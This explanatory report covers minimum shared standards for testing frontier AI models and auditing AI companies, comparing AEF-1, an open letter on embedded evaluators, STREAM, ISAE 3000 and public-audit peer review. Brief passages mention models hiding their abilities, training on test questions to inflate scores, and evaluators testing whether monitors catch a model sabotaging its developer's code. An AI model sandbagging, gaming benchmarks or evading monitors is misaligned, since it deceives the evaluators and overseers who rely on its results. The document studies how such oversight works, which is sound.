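# Minimum shared standards for evaluating AI systems and institutions, and the risks of standardisation

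## What is a minimum evaluation standard, and who applies it?

A minimum evaluation standard for artificial intelligence is a short set of requirements that every test of an AI model, or every check on the company that built it, must meet. It might specify how much access a tester gets, who may pay for the work or what the final report must contain, and it leaves everything else open. Evaluators, laws and agreements between companies increasingly call for such a minimum, mostly for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Some already exist, such as AEF-1, which covers outside tests of AI models.

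In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, each announce that an outside evaluator found their new model safe. Alder's evaluator had six weeks with the model, including a version without its safety filters. It chose its own tests, read internal records and published its full report. Birch's evaluator had four days with the product that any customer can use, ran tests that Birch had picked, and sent a draft to Birch, which cut two paragraphs before release. A hospital choosing between the two models could not tell from the announcements that the evaluations differed.

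Both arrangements exist in practice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers typically share non-public information with outsiders under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The criteria also vary. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she helps the client work out what "good" means in every engagement. The tests fit the client well, but nobody can compare one firm's results with another's. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN adds that "AI audit" can mean either a review of a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists different purposes for outside assessments, including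 building confidence in a developer's safety claims, adding an independent method and supplementing the developer's expertise.

### Writing, checking and acting

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from trade and product safety. A standard is a written, agreed specification of what something must do, or of how to make, test or report on it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, quotes a stricter formal definition that requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. By that definition, a developer's own testing policy is not a standard, however good it is, because nobody else agreed to it.

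An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and public bodies, distinguishes several types, including automatically graded capability tests, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. An evaluation produces a finding, such as that a model solved 40 of 100 problems, but it does not determine whether that score is acceptable.

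An audit uses evidence to check an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, and ends in a report. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, includes a note that someone must define the requirements before the audit, so that the auditor knows what information to look for. Auditors may use evaluations as evidence, but will usually want more than test scores. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors of AI companies access to training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

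Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Tests, inspections and audits supply the evidence, someone reviews it and decides whether the standard is met, and someone then issues a statement. The statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it and certification if a third party does. Neither is a legal guarantee in itself. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent and impartial.

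These activities form a sequence in which someone writes the standard, someone checks a product or company against it, someone checks the checker, and someone acts on the result. Workplace safety regulation in the United States shows how the middle two steps work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires products used at work to meet safety requirements and relies on private laboratories to examine them. It decides which laboratories to recognise, holds them to two international standards as well as its own rules, and audits them. The last step is clearer in children's products, where the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing and backs it with civil and criminal penalties, market surveillance and a recall system.

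The chain ends with accreditation bodies, which declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors, as Carnahan and Phelps explain. Similar bodies also peer review them. In AI, the gap is much lower in the chain. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell which auditors are able to do the work, and that he would build accreditation first.

### First, second and third parties

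The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies assessors by their relation to the thing they assess. A first party makes, supplies, owns or invests in it. A second party, such as a buyer or consumer group, has a user's interest in it. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in it.

A check is still first-party if an outside consultant carries it out on the company's behalf and under its control. Birch's evaluator is a borderline case. It ran the tests that Birch chose and let Birch edit the report, so a strict reader might well call its work a first-party assessment. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from someone else's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An auditor that no client controls may still lack impartiality because it wants another contract next year.

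People in AI use these terms loosely. Sullivan calls audit firms the "second party", which is not the ISO/IEC usage. Government testers are harder to classify. ISO/IEC counts regulators as second parties because they represent users. But Brundage and colleagues treat pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, as third-party assessment. In AI, "third party" usually means an assessor other than the model's maker or customer.

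According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's declaration, which is a first-party check, generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties exist and someone can take bad products off the market. Taking a model off the market is hard when anyone can download its trained parameters, because nobody can recall the copies. Credibility is also a problem, because companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, who do not regard such audits as independent (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

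### Four kinds of requirement

A standard can apply at different stages of the work. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish management rules, which cover how firms plan; technology rules (here called design rules), which cover how they act; and performance rules, which cover the results. This report treats disclosure as a fourth type because it comes up so often in AI. Coglianese and Lazer would not list it separately. They see publication either as a goal in its own right or, where it is meant to make managers notice the harm they cause, as an elementary management rule.

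A design requirement prescribes how something must be built. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe that must be copper, with a set gauge and diameter. The maker cannot use stainless steel even if it would work better. A similar requirement for AI is the duty to keep system logs, which Verma and colleagues list among the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Both requirements are easy to meet formally. A plumber can fit the right copper pipe but leave a leaking joint, and a company can keep logs that nobody reads or that omit the events an investigator would need.

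A performance requirement specifies a result but not the method for achieving it. The rule for the pipe would state the pressure it must withstand and how to test it. A rule for an AI model might require it to refuse 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in a set test (an invented figure). Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance rules where possible because they leave makers free to find better designs. But these rules depend on the quality of the test. A pipe maker can send its best sample to the laboratory, so it helps if certifiers also test products taken from the market. A developer can train its model on the test questions, or on others in the same format, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such a model may score higher than it would on unseen material. This is one way a measure can lose its value once people gain from improving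 it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

Management requirements set out how an organisation must run itself. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that required meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where those hazards could be controlled, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any breach. Inspectors had relied on sight and smell to check carcasses, a method that misses most microbes. The AI Act similarly requires a risk management system for high-risk AI.

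Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense when a government cannot cheaply measure the outcome it cares about and when firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI seems to fit both conditions, which may be why so many AI rules require a process. The weakness of the approach is that a firm can comply in full without changing anything, a gap between formal policy and daily practice called decoupling. For example, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, as Coglianese and Lazer described it in 2003, required firms to write plans for using fewer toxic substances and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan. It did not require firms to follow their plans, and the plans stayed confidential. The hope was that planning alone would lead firms to prevent pollution, and perhaps in some firms it did.

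A disclosure requirement specifies what an organisation must publish. For AI, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), proposes a minimum that evaluators should report, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and others can repeat it where feasible. A food manufacturer can comply with a labelling rule by using a serving size so small that the sugar looks harmless. Similarly, an AI company could answer a loosely worded disclosure rule with a very long document that leaves out what matters. Brundage and colleagues find that public information on AI rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

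### What a minimum is for

A requirement is minimal if every evaluation or organisation in scope has to meet it and anyone may go further. Fathom calls such requirements "floors, not ceilings". A minimum requirement can still be demanding. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which are degrees of confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves. They recommend the lowest, which already corresponds to the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon and consider the top two not yet feasible.

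A minimum standard's scope is separate from how demanding it is. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a safety standard for coffee pots that covers only the electrical cord, so a pot with a dangerous heating element could pass. A minimum for AI that covered only products on public sale would have a similar gap, since companies also use models internally, sometimes before anyone outside has seen them.

Supporters want a minimum standard for at least three reasons: comparability, safety and accountability. A standard that serves one may do little for the others.

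Comparability means that a reader can set two results side by side. The Network's guide divides this into how evaluators score answers and how they obtain them. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, with identical criteria and graders. But a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to adapt the prompts to that model. A rule that fixed every prompt would make results easier to compare but might hide a dangerous ability. Reporting raises a similar difficulty. Participants in a discussion summarised by UK AISI, the British institute mentioned above, left open how flexible a shared report template should be.

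A standard aimed at safety has to set a level of some kind, and whoever sets it needs evidence that meeting that level reduces harm. If all developers just ran the same test and published the same table, a buyer could rank their models and still not know whether the best one was safe enough to release.

Accountability is the least precise of the three in ordinary speech. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The obligation can be informal, or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. The consequences can range from a fine to bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum. Many audit offices, for example, can only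 expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody uses, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He also argues that transparency is not enough, because publishing a document does not ensure that any particular body will examine it.

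An AI evaluator often only collects facts, so it is not the forum in this sense. A regulator, a court, an insurer or a customer who can switch to another supplier has to judge those facts and impose consequences. A minimum standard can help by giving that forum specific requirements to ask about and judge against. Even Alder, the more open of the two invented companies, has so far only been transparent. Whether it is accountable depends on who read its evaluator's report, whether they could question Alder about it, and what they could have done if the findings had been bad.

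## What do minimum standards for testing AI models ask for?

Alder's and Birch's evaluators differed in what they could see, who chose their tests and who edited their reports. The texts proposing minimum standards for AI testing mostly cover the same points, and none is legally binding. Evaluators wrote two of them, AEF-1 and an open letter about working inside AI companies. A third, STREAM, covers what a report on a model should say about tests for dangerous abilities. Governments and developers have also issued guidance.

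### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test other people's AI models, published AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations") in December 2025. Transluce, the nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum, lists AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the other founding members include the evaluators METR and SecureBio, the research institute RAND and a group at Princeton University. The European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

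AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators need at least open-ended query access, meaning they can ask the model whatever they like, and ideally access to its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and to rerun tests with changes, and enough time to be thorough. They also decide the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

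"Enough" time for testing is hard to define because it depends on the test. Checking whether a model can write simple malware might take two days, while checking whether it hides its abilities might take two months (both figures are invented), so no fixed number of days would suit both. But if a standard asks only for "enough" time, a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what that means and both claim to comply.

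To keep evaluators independent, AEF-1 bars the company whose system is being tested from exercising organisational or financial control over them. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor's shareholding, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these terms leave large gaps. The employment question misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman cites METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where METR answered "No" on simultaneous employment although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. His source is METR's own disclosures, so METR,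 to its credit, seems to have volunteered more than the checklist requires. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same "No" without disclosing the talks.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an assessor. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

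### How one evaluator applies it

SecureBio, which tests models for abilities that matter to biological security, helped to write AEF-1 and has explained publicly how it meets each part. To meet the part on access, it tests pre-release versions as close as possible to the product that customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. Developers can refuse these requests, so SecureBio discloses which versions it had and tells readers if its access was too limited to assess something relevant.

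SecureBio accepts money from for-profit firms to cover the cost of some assessments and takes none for others. It discloses which assessments the firms funded, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove poor results. Where SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

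Under these rules, Birch's evaluation would fail on autonomy, because Birch picked the tests and cut two paragraphs. It might barely pass on access, if four days were enough to answer the evaluation's questions.

Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely private and compares a model's score on them with its score on the other tasks. A much lower score on the private set would suggest that the model had seen the other tasks in training. SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics, so that they cannot work on the particular tasks their model failed. When results are suitable for publication, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, to stop anyone taking its findings out of context.

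All of this is SecureBio's own account of its conduct. The evidence on early adoption in general also calls for caution. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to three early adopters of AEF-1: SecureBio, Transluce (for an evaluation concerning mental health) and METR (for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026). All three are founding members of the Forum. Their use of AEF-1 shows that evaluators can work with it, but not that anyone who had no part in writing it will adopt it.

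Evaluators with less money may struggle to meet AEF-1's conditions. Adan and colleagues found that none of eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of the conditions for the African participants. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A lack of funding, rather than AI companies, limited the two that came closest, a Ugandan project on speech recognition and a South African one on detecting sentiment in text. This comparison is rough, because the Forum designed AEF-1 for outside tests of developers' systems, and some conditions may have been met without being documented. But the organisations that drafted AEF-1 mostly had the necessary resources already, and a minimum that only they can meet would leave evaluation to them.

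### Evaluators inside the company

Under AEF-1, evaluators work from outside the company with whatever it agrees to provide. In September 2026, leaders of frontier developers proposed going further by pacing AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. These evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its senior staff.

The Forum published its letter on 18 September, with more than 100 signatories, a number that later passed 200. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

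1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on what they find.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to share where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies limit their non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak to the board unfiltered, and allow them to publish after a time-limited redaction process.
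4. Companies do not retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have some protection from lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after bad news.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff. Sensitive customer data is an exception.

The letter is stricter than AEF-1 on ownership, though it does not say whether a partial stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire would count. It allows published material to be redacted only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

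Seven weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how important that clause is. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

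That reason might fit under intellectual property, so the letter might allow some of the redactions. But a right to remove anything non-public is much wider than the letter allows. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still cannot check METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

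The signatories call embedding a complement to wider oversight and say it should not replace greater public transparency or broader access for independent researchers. An embedded team sees a great deal, but it is small and has access only because the company granted it.

The letter says little about what embedded evaluators should examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. For example, if a company claims that its monitoring would catch a model trying to sabotage the company's code, the evaluator could attempt such sabotage, check what the monitor flagged and report whether the claim held up. Apollo, an evaluator that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little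 influence on the company's decisions. The letter addresses the first two concerns. For the third, it offers evaluators a direct line to the board, but the board could still ignore their findings.

### STREAM

Much of what the public hears about AI testing comes from the reports that developers publish alongside new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a report should contain when it describes tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and they expect to revise it.

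They say the problem is that model reports often omit basic details. For its report on the o3 model, for example, OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but nobody could sensibly compare o3's score with scores on the original unless OpenAI documented the change.

STREAM's checklist has 28 questions under six headings. Some are alternatives, so a single test faces fewer.

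- **Threat relevance.** What danger does the test relate to, which results would be worrying or reassuring, and what does a sample question look like?
- **Construction and scoring.** How many questions are there, who or what graded the answers, and did anyone check the grading?
- **Elicitation**, meaning how the testers got the model to show what it can do. Which version did they test, and which safeguards were switched on?
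- **Model performance.** What were the scores, how uncertain are they, and how many times did the testers run the test?
- **Baseline.** How did people do on the same test, or what other comparison is there?
- **Interpretation.** What does the developer conclude, what would prove it wrong, and did anyone notably disagree?

One of the threat-relevance questions is whether the report states what results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. Suppose Alder reports that its model correctly answered 61 of 100 questions about fixing failed experiments with viruses. (These figures are invented.) If the report gives only this score, it fails the criterion, because readers can't tell whether 61 is alarming and Alder could decide afterwards that it isn't.

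Now suppose Alder adds that a score below 25 would have ruled out serious help to a novice, and that a score above 40, the average for trained biologists, calls for a study with human participants. Alder now meets the criterion, and readers can see from the score of 61 that it still needs to run that study. But the criterion doesn't determine where the thresholds should go. Alder would also meet it with thresholds of 70 and 90, and then the same score would look reassuring. Other questions on the checklist make a convenient choice easier to spot, because Alder would have to describe the biologists and how it recruited them, and say whether it had registered in advance the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

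To score a report, a third party goes through the checklist for each test, but can answer the questions on interpretation once for the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the conclusions that a company draws from them. A poor test could score very well if the report described it fully. Similarly, the report has to state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, but an answer of "one afternoon" would meet that requirement.

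Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a sample question that would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave these out of the report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that third party in the report. This is sensible and could also work for trade secrets, although it requires trust in the third party.

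STREAM and AEF-1 fit together partly because the same people worked on both. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to both, and two of STREAM's authors work at SecureBio.

### Guidance from governments and developers

The most international of these texts is the July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026). The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since refocused on the science of evaluation. Its document covers only automated evaluations, so it is of limited use for planning a study with human participants.

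Scores can still be wrong when every model's answers are scored in the same way, as the network advises. In 2025 the network ran a joint test of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. Adan and colleagues report that the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff had written new tasks on fraud and phishing for that exercise, but according to the published record, the lead institutes ran the models and supplied the scoring tools. STREAM's question about whether anyone compared the automated grader with human graders would at least reveal such a weakness.

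The paper from Canada's ISED on what evaluators should share begins by recommending that they state which risks or benefits they are testing for and whose use of the model the test represents, such as a typical user, a specialist or someone with malicious intent. A model that gives a casual user nothing dangerous may give a determined expert substantial dangerous help, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which kind of user it applies to. The paper argues for maximum transparency combined with what UK AISI calls "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, both to prevent misuse and to keep test material out of future training data. A companion piece from France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators who are short of time or money to start by working out which decision the test should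 inform.

The least demanding text is the developers' own, an August 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum. It describes a two-stage process in which a company's internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outside assessors can support either stage "where appropriate", so a company that never found it appropriate would still be following the report. The companies have since gone further in public. Apollo notes that frontier developers have committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and that some, including OpenAI, have published principles for third-party assessments.

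### Where the texts agree and conflict

The texts from evaluators and governments largely agree that a reader should know what the evaluator tested, how, and under what conditions. Almost everyone also accepts that instructions for making a weapon should stay out of a public report, but the texts disagree about commercial secrets. SecureBio lets developers flag confidential business information, the Forum's letter accepts redactions only for critical interests and limits how long the redaction process may last, and Anthropic's terms with METR covered anything non-public. This conflict is probably the most important, because the best evidence of how a frontier company manages risk is often something its competitors would like to have.

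Openness can also conflict with keeping a test usable. STREAM calls for a sample question and answer, while SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private. Evaluators can mostly achieve both by publishing one question they are willing to retire.

None of these texts requires a model to achieve a particular test result before release, or gives evaluators the power to delay release. Even the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade the audit, not the safety of the model. A company could therefore follow all of these texts, publish an alarming result in full and still release the model immediately.

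| Text | Main demands | Who decides | Pass mark for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Enough access, time and computing power; no control by the developer; disclosure of other conflicts | The evaluator chooses the scope, methods and presentation | None |
| Letter from the AI Evaluator Forum | Employee-level access, several evaluators, protection from retaliation | The evaluator has editorial control; the company gets a time-limited redaction process, on five grounds only | None |
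| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Full reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks | Whoever writes the report sets the thresholds; a third party can vouch for withheld details | None, but the report says which results would cause concern |
| Best-practice document from NAAIMES | Consistent scoring in automated tests | The evaluator adapts the prompts to each model | None |
| Paper from ISED | A stated purpose and context for each test | The evaluator holds back dangerous details | None |
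| Report of the Frontier Model Forum | Outside assessment where appropriate | The developer chooses whether to use an assessor | None |

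## Can one minimum serve models, companies, auditors and regulators?

AEF-1 and STREAM apply to tests of AI models. AI companies' safety policies, the firms that audit those companies and the government institutes that test models also need checking, and it isn't obvious that one minimum could cover them all. For example, a benchmark score can't show whether an institute is doing its job. Accountants deal with a similar range, because clients ask them to check many things besides accounts.

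### The accountants' general standard

The closest precedent is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) in 2013. It covers assurance work on sustainability reports, companies' compliance with laws, and anything else except past financial results. In assurance work, an independent practitioner gathers evidence about a claim and gives a conclusion, so that others know how far they can trust the claim.

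At least three parties take part. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the report. In an audit of Birch, the less open of the two invented companies, the practitioner would be an audit firm and the users might include the hospital choosing a model. If the work served only Birch, IAASB would class it as consulting.

The practitioner may accept the work only if the criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging the claim, have five qualities:

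- Relevance: they produce information that helps the users make decisions.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they produce information that is free from bias.
- Understandability: the users can understand that information.

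"Safe" would fail as a criterion on its own, because ISAE 3000 rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Similarly, Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that an auditor cannot check the claim that a system is fair, but can check whether it selects people from different groups at balanced rates, within a stated tolerance.

The users must also be able to see the criteria, or they can't tell what the conclusion means. Even then, two suitable sets of criteria can give different answers. In an example from the IAASB, one practitioner measures customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. ISAE 3000 alone would therefore not make reports on Alder and Birch comparable. Someone would also have to choose the same criteria for both.

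The practitioner needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and must consider evidence for and against the claim. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. If the client's terms would rule out a conclusion from the start, the practitioner must refuse the job as assurance work, unless the law requires it. A practitioner with access only to the public product, like Birch's evaluator, would probably have to refuse a request for a conclusion about what the model could do without its safety filters.

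ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, Birch followed its safety policy." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and states the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that Birch broke its policy." The report must then state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. A practitioner cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because they lack enough evidence.

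This distinction would be useful in AI evaluation. An evaluator who reports finding no dangerous ability is also making a negative statement, and readers could easily take it to mean that the model is safe. But "limited" covers a wide range. According to the IAASB, it runs from just more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, and practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify it. Readers therefore have to rely on the summary of the work, which ISAE 3000 requires.

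Few accountants could judge a test of a model's knowledge of virology. ISAE 3000 lets accountants use outside experts if they check each expert's competence and objectivity, but the accountants remain responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for assurance work that begins on or after 15 December 2026.

Brown thinks ISAE 3000 already supplies the procedure that people in AI keep trying to reinvent, but that suitable criteria are missing. He has an interest in this view, because his firm sells audits and lobbied for the European Union to base its audits of large online platforms on ISAE 3000. But he also acknowledges a weakness in those audits. Auditors could check whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but they mostly had no agreed criteria for how its algorithms should behave, so each firm wrote its own.

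ISO 42006, a newer standard specific to AI, does not fill this gap. Compact's *AI Assurance Strategies for Black Box Models* points out that the standard sets requirements for auditing how a company manages AI but does not cover the assurance of individual systems.

### How public auditors check each other

Auditors can also do poor work, so someone has to check them. A government institute that tests AI is most like a national audit office, which examines public spending and has no equivalent in its own country that could easily review it. These offices belong to the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI).

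INTOSAI's *Principles of Transparency and Accountability* (2019) commit audit offices to much of what they expect from others. The offices tell the audited body which criteria they will use and let it comment on the findings. They prevent conflicts of interest, follow up on their recommendations and publish their conclusions unless special laws make them confidential. They may also invite a peer review, in which auditors from other countries assess how the office works.

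INTOSAI's *Peer Review Guidelines* (2019) describe a fairly gentle process. Most offices volunteer, although a few, including those of the United States and Indonesia, are required to undergo reviews. The office agrees the scope with its reviewers to suit its own needs and wishes. Reviewers do not normally assess the quality of individual audits, and the office can ignore their recommendations. INTOSAI warns against two offices taking turns to review each other, because people may doubt their objectivity. Its principles say that offices publicly report the results of peer reviews, but the guidelines call this good practice and leave the decision to the office.

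A peer review can be stricter than the guidelines require. American auditing standards require the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, to undergo peer review. In GAO's *International Peer Review of the Performance and Financial Audit Practices* (2023), a team from Norway, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden selected 24 performance audits and three financial audits and checked the files against the standards. For three performance audits, it also examined the evidence behind the main findings. The team gave GAO a "Pass" and found that it had acted on all seven open suggestions from earlier reviews, but that some reports presented their criteria less clearly than others.

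GAO has received the highest rating in every peer review. Readers can't tell from the ratings whether its work is consistently good or reviewers are reluctant to fail a respected colleague. The published details are more useful because they show how many files the review team opened, who chose them and what the team criticised.

### A candidate list of shared requirements

These texts overlap enough with AEF-1 and STREAM to suggest seven requirements for any assessment. The list is this report's synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it.

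1. **A stated claim.** The assessor says exactly what the assessment was meant to establish.
2. **Criteria fixed in advance.** The assessor decides how to judge the claim before seeing the results. ISAE 3000 makes suitable criteria a condition of accepting the work, and INTOSAI puts them in the plan for a peer review.
3. **Evidence a critic could examine.** ISAE 3000 requires records that an experienced outsider could follow. This requirement adds that at least one outsider who might disagree can actually see them.
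4. **Declared interests.** ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to state that they comply with a code of ethics that covers independence. As in AEF-1, assessors would also have to disclose the interests themselves.
5. **Stated limits.** The report says what the assessor could not see and what the method cannot show.
6. **Publication, including bad results.** This comes from INTOSAI's principles and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. ISAE 3000 does not require it, and a practitioner can restrict a report to particular users.
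7. **A route for correction.** The assessed body can respond, other people can point out errors, and the assessor reports what changed as a result. ISAE 3000 includes a narrower duty to respond to later facts that might have altered the report.

The list leaves out the assessor's competence, although ISAE 3000 requires it. An assessment by someone who doesn't understand the subject is of very little use, but the skills needed to assess a model and a government institute differ so much that each needs its own competence rule.

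### The list applied to three objects

Suppose an evaluator tests whether Alder's model could help someone misuse viruses. An audit firm checks whether Birch follows its safety framework, the company's written policy on which risks it will accept and how it will manage them. Foreign reviewers assess a national institute that tests AI models. The details in the table are invented.

| Requirement | Test of Alder's model | Audit of Birch's framework | Peer review of the institute |
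|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives novices no serious help with virus experiments | Birch reviewed the test results before each of this year's nine releases | The institute follows its published method, and no developer or minister changes its findings |
| Criteria | Questions, grading rules and score limits | What counts as a review, and who must sign it | The institute's legal mandate and published method |
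| Evidence | Model version, prompts, answers and grades | Dated records, interviews and release files that the auditor picks | Drafts, letters and test files that the reviewers pick |
| Interests | The evaluator's funding and job offers | The auditor's other work for Birch | The reviewers' ties to the institute and to developers |
| Limits | Written answers do not show what a novice could do in a laboratory | The auditor did not judge whether the framework was strict enough | The reviewers did not see classified tests |
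| Publication | The score, even if it is alarming, but not the dangerous questions | Two releases went out before any review | Three test reports reached developers too late to affect a release |
| Correction | A reader finds a grading error, and the evaluator rescores the test | Birch responds, and the auditor checks again after six months | The institute responds, and the reviewers return after two years |

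The requirements fit all three objects fairly well and would expose similar weaknesses in each. If Birch chose which release files its auditor saw, or the institute chose which test files its reviewers saw, a reader would have the same reason to doubt either result.

The metrics do not carry over from one case to another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, distinguish the criterion, which describes a good answer, from the metric, which turns performance into a number. They warn that people who confuse the two may lose the ability to ask whether the metric is appropriate. In Alder's test, the criterion might be whether an answer would rescue a failed experiment, and the metric would be the share of questions for which it did. For Birch, the obvious metric is the share of reviews completed, which is seven out of nine, but this could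 mislead if the two missing reviews concerned its most powerful models. Judging the institute by the number of tests it completes would reward it for doing quick ones.

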